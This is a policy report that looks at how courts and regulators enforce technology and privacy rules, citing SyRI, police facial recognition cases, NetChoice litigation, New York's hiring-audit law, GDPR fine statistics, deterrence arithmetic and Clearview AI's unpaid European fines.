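SyRI was a Dutch government system that combined work, tax, housing, debt and other records to flag people who might be committing fraud. Officials used it only in poorer neighbourhoods. In 2018 a coalition of civil rights groups, a council representing benefit claimants and two individuals sued the state, and the country's largest union federation joined them.

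The Hague District Court (2020) ruled for the coalition on 5 February. It accepted that the state may use technology against fraud but held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had kept its risk models secret, so nobody could check how the system selected people or whether it discriminated.

The court declared the legislation non-binding, which ended SyRI, and the state did not appeal. But ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comite voor Mensenrechten et al v Netherlands* notes that the judges refused to order the government to disclose the risk models or destroy the data it had already gathered. People in the targeted neighbourhoods therefore never learned how the system had assessed them. The ruling also did not stop other programs, and Rotterdam kept scoring its welfare recipients with a separate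 algorithm until 2021.

In 2020 the government also sent parliament a bill on sharing data between public bodies and companies. The coalition that had defeated SyRI called it "Super SyRI" and urged the Senate to reject it, according to Privacy First's *Civil rights coalition*. The Senate approved it in 2024, and according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024), it took effect on 1 March 2025 for four existing partnerships that deal with organized crime, money laundering and people who need both care and supervision. Computable reports that officials must notify people when they exchange data about them, with exceptions. The new act is more open than SyRI and has a different purpose, but its passage shows that the 2020 ruling did little to restrict data-linking in general.

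### Police facial recognition after Bridges

British police also stopped using a technology after a court ruled against them, but they later resumed. South Wales Police began testing live facial recognition in 2017. Cameras scan everyone who passes, and software compares each face with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people. If there is no match, the system deletes the image. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was near the cameras in Cardiff city centre that December and at an arms fair in March 2018. He sued with the support of the organisation Liberty.

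Bridges lost in the High Court, then largely won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020. In *The Queen (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020), the judges unanimously found that no clear rules limited where officers could use the cameras or whom they could put on a watchlist. They also found that the force's data protection assessment was deficient and that it had not taken reasonable steps to check the software for racial or sexual bias. The supplier had kept details of its training data confidential, but the judges did not accept this as an excuse. They rejected Bridges's argument that the scanning was disproportionate, because they thought the benefits were potentially great and the impact on him minor.

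The Court of Appeal's *Order* (2020) contains three declarations that a police force had broken the law in its use of facial recognition, but no injunction against using the cameras. Each side paid its own costs.

South Wales Police paused its use of live facial recognition, then restarted trials in March 2022, almost 18 months after the ruling, according to Jacques's *South Wales Police to resume trial deployments of live facial recognition technology* (2022). In April 2023 the National Physical Laboratory reported that the software was biased at some settings, but that police could choose settings at which it wasn't. ITV News' *South Wales Police to bring back facial recognition cameras* (2023) reports that the force then resumed regular use, while campaigners objected that police shouldn't use any tool that can discriminate.

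South Wales Police had scanned roughly 500,000 faces in about 50 deployments before the ruling. Liberty Investigates' *Live facial recognition cameras may become 'commonplace' as police use soars* (2025) counted nearly 4.7 million faces scanned across all forces in 2024. Police sent out vans with the cameras at least 256 times that year, up from 63 in 2023. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using the technology, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science office. London's Metropolitan Police received 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which ten were wrong, and made 962 arrests. With so few false alerts, it is harder to oppose the cameras as inaccurate, but people can still object that police are checking millions of people they don't suspect of anything.

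One of the people the software misidentified was Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker. Near London Bridge in February 2024, it matched him to a picture of his brother, and officers threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He sued with Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, using two of the barristers who had represented Bridges. Big Brother Watch reports that before any judge heard the case, the Metropolitan Police reviewed its policy, stopped putting "victims" and "associates" of wanted people on watchlists as broad categories, and paid Thompson a settlement.

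In April 2026 the High Court ruled against the two claimants in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), their challenge to the rewritten policy. The police may now use the cameras only at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect events and important sites, or when intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. Senior officers must authorize each use and consider whether it is proportionate. The judges held that these rules cured the faults identified in *Bridges*. They didn't decide whether the policy itself was proportionate or discriminatory, because the claimants hadn't challenged it on either ground. Thompson plans to appeal.

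The 2020 ruling made police write rules and test their software, and the 2024 lawsuit narrowed the watchlists, but neither reduced the number of people scanned. When a court objects only to missing rules, the defendant learns fairly clearly which rules to write and can then carry on. In May 2026 the Metropolitan Police used facial recognition cameras at a protest for the first time, according to Statewatch's *England* (2026), and in November it was testing handheld scanners with 100 officers, according to Big Brother Watch (2026). Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026) found that councils in Preston and North Tyneside each run more than 100 facial recognition cameras of their own.

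Parliament has still not passed a law specifically on police facial recognition. On 4 November 2026 the government promised one, along with a watchdog that could ask a court to ban a non-compliant force from using the technology (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). It had already announced money for 40 camera vans on top of the first ten. The bill was not yet before Parliament on 17 November, when the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed the plan but asked how the watchdog's oversight would work and whether it would have enough resources (*Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response*, 2026).

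### Developers as right-holders

The Dutch government and the British police could only defend themselves in these cases. In the United States, a company can also challenge the law itself, because companies have constitutional rights too, including free speech. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, has challenged social media laws in more than a dozen states.

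Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 that limited how large platforms could remove or rank posts. NetChoice sued, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But a majority also said that a platform engages in protected speech when it selects and orders other people's posts according to its own standards. The majority left open whether this applies to a feed that responds only to what users do, such as how long they watch. A right not to be manipulated by an algorithm would probably raise that question.

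Results since then have been mixed. In spring 2025 federal judges permanently blocked laws in Arkansas and Ohio that required parental consent for children to open social media accounts. That August the Supreme Court let a similar Mississippi law stay in force while NetChoice's challenge continued, although Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. In September a federal appeals court upheld most of a California law restricting "addictive" feeds for children. A judge blocked another California law, on the design of websites that children use, in 2023 before it took effect, and again in 2025.

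Challenges to AI laws are newer:

| Law | Who challenged it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Two California laws on deceptive AI-generated election content | X, the satirical site Babylon Bee and others | A judge struck down both in August 2025, one on free speech grounds and the other because federal law protects platforms |
| California's requirement that AI developers publish a summary of their training data | xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok | A judge refused to block it in March 2026 |
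| Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by AI | xAI, joined by the US Justice Department | The legislature replaced it with a narrower law in May 2026, before any ruling on xAI's arguments |

The Colorado suit may have contributed to that result, but companies had also lobbied against the law for two years, and the legislature had already postponed it. The suit cost xAI little compared with complying in every state that might have copied Colorado.

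Courts don't always accept free speech defenses. When civil liberties groups sued the facial recognition company Clearview AI in Illinois, the company argued that making faceprints from public photos was speech. In 2021 a judge let the case go ahead, and Clearview later agreed to stop selling its database to most private companies across the country. In May 2025, early in a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech. The company later settled. These cases suggest that a duty to ask permission before recording someone is easier to defend than a rule about what a system may say or recommend. But Vermont lost a 2011 case over its rule on selling prescription records, so even a privacy law is at risk if it singles out particular buyers or uses.

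Some legislators want to give developers and users more rights. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which the governor signed in April 2025, lets government restrict the private use of computing resources for lawful purposes only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest in public health or safety. American judges apply a similar test to laws that restrict speech, and governments often lose. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts model bills, has promoted the idea to other states.

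Montana's act is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can override it with an AI law. It is more likely to restrain state agencies and city councils. No court seems to have applied it yet. In the session that passed the act, Montana's legislators also extended the state's genetic privacy law to neural data, so they evidently didn't think the right to compute ruled out protecting brain recordings. A constitutional version, which New Hampshire legislators have proposed, would be much more powerful because it could defeat statutes that conflict with it.

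### Speed, expertise, reach and follow-up

Anyone assessing a technology right should find out how long a ruling normally takes and what the defendant may do in the meantime.

| Dispute | Who sued | Time from suing to the ruling | What happened meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI | Civil rights groups | About two years | The SyRI law stayed in force |
| *Bridges* | A person scanned by police | Almost two years, including the appeal | Police kept scanning crowds |
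| Thompson and Carlo | A person misidentified and a campaigner | Almost two years | The Metropolitan Police scanned 4.2 million faces in 2025 |
| California's law on websites that children use | NetChoice | Nine months to the first injunction | The law had not yet taken effect |

NetChoice got a faster result partly because American judges treat even a brief loss of free speech as serious enough to justify an order before trial. They are less used to treating a brief loss of privacy that way. A statute can reduce this imbalance by letting a judge suspend a data practice once the plaintiff shows she will probably win.

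Judges also need evidence about how a system works, and court procedure may exclude it. In Thompson and Carlo's case, the High Court refused the claimants' expert reports on how much of London the policy covered because they dealt with the cameras' reach and effectiveness instead of the legal question. It also gave little or no weight to much of Carlo's testimony because she was acting as an advocate. The SyRI and *Bridges* judges could decide without technical expertise because they expected the public body to show that its system was sound. A legislature can put the same burden on companies, so that a headset maker loses if it can't document what it did with a recording.

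An order may also protect only the person who asked for it, as when Chile's Supreme Court told Emotiv to erase one man's recordings. A ruling on a law or policy reaches more people, but other bodies may be able to avoid it, as Rotterdam did with its separate algorithm. The Colombian court issued the broadest orders discussed here. Its judges were willing to tell a government how to run its insurance system, and the constitution let them combine individual cases. Most courts would be reluctant to issue such orders unless a statute required them to.

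After a ruling, someone has to check that the defendant obeys. Colombia's court set up a special chamber to monitor compliance with its health ruling, and the chamber was still demanding reports from the government years later. Nobody had that job after *Bridges*, and the Metropolitan Police's watchlists came before a judge only through a crowdfunded lawsuit involving a man who had been misidentified. A court can check a company's compliance more easily if the law requires the company to file proof by a fixed date that it has deleted the data, and imposes a penalty for each day the proof is late.

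## Whether a regulator can find breaches and act on them

Courts act only when someone sues, and people don't sue over breaches they don't know about. A rejected job applicant, for example, usually can't tell whether a person or a program turned her down. A regulator can inspect a company without waiting for a lawsuit, so it may be the only body that could find hidden breaches. But New York City's regulator has found almost no breaches of the city's law on hiring software. Europe's data protection authorities receive more than 100,000 complaints a year but fine few of the companies involved.

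### A law that employers apply to themselves

In 2023 New York City became the first place to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars an employer from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

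The auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, the rate at which the software selects one group divided by the rate for the group with the highest rate. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination (the *four-fifths rule*). Local Law 144 sets no minimum. In one of the city's worked examples, a tool that scores candidates for "culture fit" gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33. Under this law, the employer could keep using the tool after publishing that figure, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

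The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, interpreted those words narrowly. An employer is covered if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. A company that weighs a program's score, a work sample and a phone interview equally needs no audit, but one that gives the score 40 percent and the other two 30 percent each does. Companies don't have to tell the department how they weigh the score, so each in effect decides for itself whether the law applies.

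For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the law's first months. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the law's definition of covered tools until most companies considered theirs exempt. They also read the 46 comments from the last public consultation on the rules. Civil society groups sent 13 of them, but unions, which rarely represent job applicants, took little part.

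### Counting audits from outside

Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), a Cornell-led study, tested what a determined applicant could find. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with a job open in New York at the time, only 14 had posted an audit.

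The other employers may not have broken the law. An employer with no audit online may not use such software, may have decided that its use falls outside the definition, or may have posted the audit where no one can find it. A missing notice may have gone out by email. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance": outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, because outsiders don't know which employers the law covers. Consumer Reports emailed the employers to check the results, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about employers such as warehouses and restaurants.

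The published audits probably overrepresent tools with good results. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that threshold. Some auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Those clients probably feared lawsuits more than fines. An employer fined the maximum every day for a year would owe $547,500, and the chance of that is remote. Publishing a bad ratio gives every rejected applicant evidence for a discrimination suit that could cost far more.

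A larger search a year later had similar trouble. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116, covering about 2 percent of the Fortune 500. By one industry estimate, more than 98 percent of those companies use software to manage applications, though not all such software scores applicants. The city keeps no central register of audits, and some employers posted each year's audit at the same web address, overwriting the previous one.

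Many audits also lacked data on applicants' race or sex, which can hide a low ratio. Suppose software passes 200 of 400 men and 168 of 400 women, so the women's pass rate is 0.84 times the men's. Another 200 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 200 were women and only 40 passed, the true ratio would be 0.69. Gerchick and colleagues found that counting applicants with missing data could often put these tools' ratios below the 0.8 threshold.

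### What the state's auditors found

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies and doesn't report to the city's mayor, published an audit in December 2025 of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). The auditors tested one likely reason, that complaints weren't getting through, by calling 311, the city's general hotline, as if they wanted to complain. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the test calls never reached the department. One caller was advised to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises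 Improvements*.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, including doubts about the independence of the companies' auditors and the data those auditors used. No one has fully investigated these. The department's choice of companies seems a more serious weakness. It took the 32 names from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits, so it checked only companies that had already tried to comply by publishing one.

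The department said it lacked the skills and the money. In Mayuga (2025), *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, the department's head at the time told the city council that it was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, and that the previous mayor had provided no new resources for the law. She also mentioned the small number of complaints and promised an "education-first approach". The department told the state's auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But a low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance when applicants rarely know that software scored them and the hotline loses most callers. The department could also have asked the city's technology office for expertise, but rarely did.

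The law's share of the blame is less clear. Wright and colleagues read it as giving the department no power to investigate proactively, while the state's auditors concluded that it allows proactive enforcement. The text lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct a violation but creates no special power of inspection. But the commissioner has a general power to issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), so the department could probably have demanded more information than employers chose to publish.

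### New York since the audit

The department accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, more use of the technology office, and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why so few people complain, set up a way to find breaches without relying on complaints, or fully investigate the violations the auditors had flagged. These steps would have done the most to improve detection.

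Zohran Mamdani became mayor in January 2026 and chose Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to run the department. The department now has a larger budget, more staff and a research and analytics division. In September the city recovered $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Wins Record $131.5 Million From DoorDash for Delivery Workers*, 2026). The new division helped, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*.

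The same department can therefore be effective at enforcing a different law. Delivery apps record trips and payments, so an analyst can compare what a company paid with what it owed. Local Law 144 produces no comparable record. The department would first have to ask employers which tools they use and how much weight they give the scores. It could start with large companies that have published nothing.

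There is no sign yet of a public fine under Local Law 144. In August 2026, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still said only that enforcement could tighten if the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection followed the auditors' advice. The department's official page about the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, lists outreach events only from May 2023. A bill introduced in May would create an AI oversight office inside the department, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026). The office would take complaints and recommend action but couldn't impose fines itself. In October, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026), Levine presented an AI strategy that emphasized enforcing existing laws, for which Local Law 144 would be an obvious place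 to start.

The law changed some employers' behaviour without any enforcement. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some stopped using the tools, and one company told Wright and colleagues that it uses them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Sony similarly kept its robot dog out of Illinois because of the state's biometric law. Cautious companies may avoid a legal risk even if no one is checking for breaches, but the law has little effect on a company that correctly guesses this.

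### How often Europe's regulators impose fines

Europe's data protection authorities receive plenty of complaints, so their record is a better test of whether regulators act on what they learn. The campaign group noyb analysed statistics from the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, and calculated that an average of 1.3 percent of cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. These cases include both complaints and investigations that an authority opened itself.

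| Authority | Cases ending in a fine | Roughly one fine in every |
|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 6.84% | 15 cases |
| Bulgaria | 4.19% | 24 cases |
| Cyprus | 3.12% | 32 cases |
| *Average* | *1.3%* | *77 cases* |
| Ireland | 0.26% | 385 cases |
| Poland | 0.18% | 556 cases |
| France | 0.10% | 1,000 cases |
| Netherlands | 0.03% | 3,300 cases |

The European Commission's 2024 report on the GDPR counted more than 6,680 fines, worth about €4.2 billion in total, and more than 100,000 complaints a year. If 6,680 fines are 1.3 percent of all cases, there were about 514,000 cases, which is roughly what that rate of complaints would produce over five and a half years.

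The ranking of countries is less reliable than the average, because authorities don't all count complaints the same way. An office that records every email complaint as a case will have a lower rate than one that filters them first. noyb also compares Spain's 378 data protection fines in 2022, from 15,128 complaints, with the 3.7 million speeding tickets Spain issued that year. The comparison is unfair for most privacy complaints, because they need an investigation, while a speed camera proves the offence by itself. It is fairer when a company ignores a customer's request for a copy of her data, because the company normally has a month to answer and the authority needs to check little more than whether it did.

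Regulators have two replies. The first is that many complaints are weak. In 2024 the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights published interviews with staff from all the national authorities. Many said that large numbers of trivial or unfounded complaints took time away from investigations they would start themselves. The law lets them decline only requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive, so they must open a file for a dispute over a neighbour's security camera just as they would for a complaint about an AI developer.

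A fine is only one of ten corrective powers in the GDPR, which also include reprimands, orders to delete data and bans on using it. In September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that an authority may find a breach and still impose no fine if the company has already corrected the breach. Some of the other powers can affect a developer faster than a fine would. On 30 March 2023 Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service four weeks later, with more information for users and a way to object to the use of their data for training. In August 2024 the Irish authority went to court over X's use of Europeans' posts to train its chatbot Grok, and X agreed within days to suspend that use.

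These are good examples, but other figures suggest that the Dutch authority, at least, was not replacing fines with orders. According to the Commission's report, German authorities issued 3,261 decisions with corrective measures in 2022, while the Dutch issued 17. The published statistics don't show how many complaints were justified or what happened to each, so they can't settle the argument.

Enforcement looks much stronger when measured in money instead of cases. DLA Piper's survey of January 2026 put all GDPR fines since 2018 at about €7.1 billion, with €1.2 billion of that in 2025 alone. But a few decisions account for most of the money. By noyb's figures, Ireland imposed an average of €476 million a year between 2018 and 2023 and Luxembourg €124 million, together about €3.6 billion of the €4.29 billion total for those six years. Luxembourg's share is almost entirely one fine of €746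 million against Amazon.

A large AI developer therefore has some reason to fear a very large fine, though perhaps years after the breach, while a small headset company can reasonably expect a complaint to cost it nothing. Fines can also influence companies that aren't fined. In a noyb survey of data protection professionals, 67.4 percent said that a fine against their own company would push its managers towards compliance, and 61.5 percent said the same of fines against other companies. Although noyb campaigns for more fines, the answers are plausible, and a regulator that rarely fines anyone loses most of the effect on other companies.

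### Why regulators don't act

Authorities most often blame weak enforcement on a lack of money. That is probably part of the reason, but noyb points out that some authorities' budgets rose by as much as 130 percent between 2020 and 2024. The Dutch authority's budget rose by 62 percent without a significant increase in fines. In 2023 it spent almost €37 million and imposed €1.98 million in fines. Income from fines is a poor measure of a regulator, since one that companies feared would collect very little, but such a regulator would normally have brought some well-known cases.

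Regulators are shorter of technical experts than of money. In 2020 the browser company Brave found that only five of 28 national authorities had more than ten technical specialists. That number has presumably grown, but AI developers pay salaries that public offices cannot match. An authority without engineers can check whether a privacy notice exists far more easily than it can check whether a model has retained someone's data.

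The GDPR adds another problem by giving the lead in cross-border cases to the authority where the company has its main European base. Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok all have theirs in Ireland. If a woman in Vienna complains about Meta, the Austrian authority passes the case to the Irish authority, which investigates and writes a draft decision. The other authorities then have four weeks to object, and if they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board decides by vote. In December 2020 the Irish authority proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million for telling users too little about their data. Other authorities objected, and after the Board's decision in 2021 the fine was €225 million.

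Having one lead regulator spares companies from contradictory orders, but it makes everyone in the EU depend on one office in Ireland, a country of about five million people. Ireland also relies on these companies for jobs and a large share of its tax revenue. No one can show that this has influenced a decision, and the office has become tougher. It fined LinkedIn €310 million in 2024 and TikTok €530 million in 2025, and no other authority objected to its draft decision in either case.

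France's cookie rules come from a separate law with no lead authority. The French regulator used them to fine Google €100 million in 2020, €150 million in 2021 and €325 million in 2025. Although France is near the bottom of noyb's ranking, its regulator was evidently willing to act against a large company when it didn't have to wait for Dublin. Cookies are also unusually easy to police, because an inspector can open a website and see what it stores before she clicks anything, but nobody can inspect a company's sale of brain recordings that way.

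Long procedures are partly a result of the lead system. LinkedIn's fine came six years after a French organisation complained in 2018. The EU has adopted a regulation to speed up cross-border cases, which will apply from April 2027. It gives authorities 15 months to investigate, or 12 for simpler cases, and allows up to 12 more months for the most complex ones. All authorities will use the same test for whether a complaint is admissible. The lead authority must tell the others early what it thinks the main issues are, so they can disagree before it writes a draft.

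If authorities meet the new deadlines, a case like LinkedIn's would take a little over two years instead of six. But the regulation leaves the Irish authority in charge of the same companies and gives it no more staff, and a complainant doesn't automatically win if the authority misses a deadline. noyb opposed the regulation because it expected the extra procedural steps to slow cases down. The first cases under the new rules will show whether noyb was right, probably not before 2028.

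The last cause is political direction. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, argues that regulators have the powers they need but lack the will to use them. This is hard to prove from statistics, because unwilling and overloaded offices both issue few fines. New York is a clearer case, because the city's approach to enforcement changed while the text of Local Law 144 stayed the same. One mayor gave the department the law without the means to enforce it, the next one's commissioner preferred education, and the current one wants to be known for enforcement.

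### Signs of a regulator able to act

Someone assessing a new right can check, before any case arises, whether the regulator can demand evidence from a company that hasn't admitted to anything. The GDPR lets authorities order a company to hand over information and give access to its premises and equipment. For neural data, an inspector would need logs showing who received each recording, so a law should require companies to keep them. The law should also define its coverage by facts that an inspector can verify. Wright and colleagues suggest that New York's law should cover any system that produces a score or ranking of job seekers, however the employer claims to use it.

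Another sign is that the regulator looks for breaches without waiting for complaints. In 2024 Britain's Information Commissioner published the results of voluntary audits of companies that make AI recruitment tools. The auditors found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates by protected characteristics, and that others guessed applicants' gender or ethnicity from their names. They made almost 300 recommendations. New York's department, which reviewed published documents, found one problem. Auditing vendors also means that a single correction can reach thousands of employers.

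A regulator can also estimate how common breaches are by inspecting companies at random, including those that say the law doesn't apply to them. If it inspected 100 New York employers and found 30 using covered tools without an audit, the true share would probably be between about 21 and 39 percent. Random checks are less effective at catching the worst offenders. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues had inspectors visit a random group of factories about twice as often as usual. Pollution hardly fell, because the inspectors had already used their discretion to target the dirtiest plants. A regulator with a small budget might therefore inspect a modest random sample to measure the breach rate and spend the rest of its budget following leads.

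If a law relies on private auditors, the regulator has to check them too. New York's law relies on bias auditors whom employers choose and pay. Factories in Gujarat also chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit whatever the true level. In another experiment there, Duflo and colleagues had the auditors paid from a central fund, assigned them to factories at random, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. The auditors reported more honestly, and the factories then polluted less.

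Published case counts let outsiders notice when a regulator stops enforcing. noyb could calculate its 1.3 percent figure only because European authorities report their numbers, whereas only a state audit revealed what New York's department had done in two years. The most useful figures are the number of complaints, how many the regulator upheld, what it ordered in each, how many investigations it opened itself, and how long they took. A regulator that doesn't publish the share of complaints it upheld can always answer that the complaints were weak.

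Independence is harder to judge from a legal text. EU law requires data protection authorities to be completely independent, and in 2014 the Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had violated this requirement by ending its commissioner's term early. Governments can influence an authority more quietly through its budget and appointments. In 2025 Ireland appointed a former public policy director at WhatsApp as one of its three data protection commissioners. Her experience might well help the office understand the companies it regulates, but campaigners questioned whether she could be impartial.

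The drafters of a law can let people challenge a regulator that does nothing, though they can't guarantee good appointments to it. Under the GDPR, a person can take a data protection authority to court if it doesn't deal with her complaint or fails to tell her about its progress or outcome within three months. She can also challenge a decision to reject her complaint, and in 2023 the Court of Justice held that judges must review such decisions in full. New York City's Local Law 144 on automated hiring tools gives job applicants no such right.

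## Whether the remedy costs more than the breach gains

A regulator that finds a breach still has to make it unprofitable. The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of how large a penalty must be in 1968. Suppose a company gains *G* from a breach and has a probability *p* of paying a sanction of size *S*. If it cares only about money, the sanction deters it when

*p* × *S* > *G*

so the sanction has to be more than 1/*p* times the gain. If we take *p* from noyb's finding that 1.3 percent of European data protection cases ended in a fine, the fine has to be about 77 times the gain. A headset company that made €100,000 by selling brain recordings without permission would have to face a fine of €7.7 million.

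The GDPR caps fines at €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a small company, a 1.3 percent chance of the maximum fine costs €260,000 on average, so any breach worth more than that is profitable. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, a breach has to be worth more than €52 million to be profitable.

### The probability of paying

The 1.3 percent is a rate per case, but a company deciding whether to break the law needs the rate per breach. The rate per case is too low to the extent that some cases involve no breach or repeat someone else's complaint, and too high to the extent that breaches never become cases. Suppose half of all cases are unfounded, so that 2.6 percent of the genuine ones end in a fine. If people also report only one breach in ten, the rate per breach is 0.26 percent, and the fine has to be 385 times the gain. Assuming half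 of cases are unfounded, the two errors would cancel out only if people reported half of all breaches, which is implausible for something as hidden as the sale of recordings. So 1.3 percent is probably too high an estimate of the rate per breach, and 77 times the gain too low an estimate of the fine needed.

To make a company pay, an authority has to find the breach, impose a sanction, defend it on appeal and collect the money. If the chances of success at these steps are 50, 40, 70 and 90 percent, the chance that the company pays, *p*, is about 13 percent, and the fine has to be about eight times the gain to offset it. If the chance at any step is zero, the size of the fine makes no difference. Delay also helps the company. If it can earn 10 percent a year on its money, a €100 fine paid six years after the breach costs it only about €56 in present terms.

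Legislators could respond to a low *p* by raising *S*, but larger fines have two problems that raising *p* avoids. European law requires fines to be proportionate, and few judges would accept one 77 times the gain. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so a €200 million fine deters a start-up with €2 million in the bank no more than a €2 million fine does.

### Clearview AI in Europe

Clearview AI, a New York company, copies photos of faces from public websites and sells searches of them, mostly to police. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back other pictures of that person, with links to the pages they came from. PPC Land reports that the database holds more than 60 billion images and lists the fines that four EU authorities have imposed:

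| Country | Date | Fine | Penalty for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million | None listed |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | None listed |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | €100,000 a day after two months |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million | More than €5 million |

In 2023 France added €5.2 million, or 52 days at the daily rate, which brought the total to nearly €96 million. The French regulator confirmed that Clearview had paid none of its penalties, according to TechCrunch's *France privacy watchdog fines Clearview again*. Solomon (2025) found that the company doesn't appear to have deleted Europeans' data either.

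Clearview can ignore the fines because it has no establishment in the EU, and therefore probably nothing there for officials to seize. The GDPR requires such a company to appoint a representative in the EU, but Clearview never has, so authorities have trouble even delivering their decisions. Vlačihová reports in *60 miliard tváří* that the Greek authority failed to serve its decision on the company. Three years after the Italian fine, a member of Italy's authority was still working with the US Federal Trade Commission to notify Clearview officially, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* (2025). Notifying the company wouldn't guarantee payment, because American courts traditionally refuse to collect other governments' fines.

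European regulators had more success with Clearview's customers. Sweden fined its police about €250,000 in 2021 for using the service, and the Dutch authority warned Dutch organisations of possible heavy fines. This probably closed much of the European market, but Clearview earns its money elsewhere.

The British case has been going on for more than four years. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner fined Clearview £7.5 million and ordered it to delete UK residents' data. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction. The Upper Tribunal allowed his appeal in part in *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025), holding that British data protection law applies because Clearview's clients use the service to identify people and analyse their behaviour (Reuters, *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations*).

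The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge on 19–21 October 2026. One of Clearview's arguments is that its work for foreign police and security services falls outside the law (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). The Commissioner has the support of the charity Privacy International, which replies that a private company can't rely on its clients' immunity. The court had apparently not ruled by early December. If the Commissioner wins, a lower tribunal still has to consider the fine itself, and he would then have to collect it in the United States.

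Clearview seems to take the deletion order more seriously than the fine. According to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026), the company argues that the order could end its business. A photo doesn't usually show where the person in it lives, so Clearview might have to delete far more than British faces to be sure of complying.

On 28 October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Austria has made some GDPR breaches a crime, as the regulation allows. Prosecutors don't appear to have acted publicly in the 13 months since. The offence carries at most a year in prison, probably too little for extradition from the United States, so the threat would mainly affect managers who want to travel to Europe. It might still bother them more than a fine nobody can collect. The Dutch authority has also said it would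 investigate whether it can hold the managers personally liable.

### What gives a regulator a hold on a foreign company

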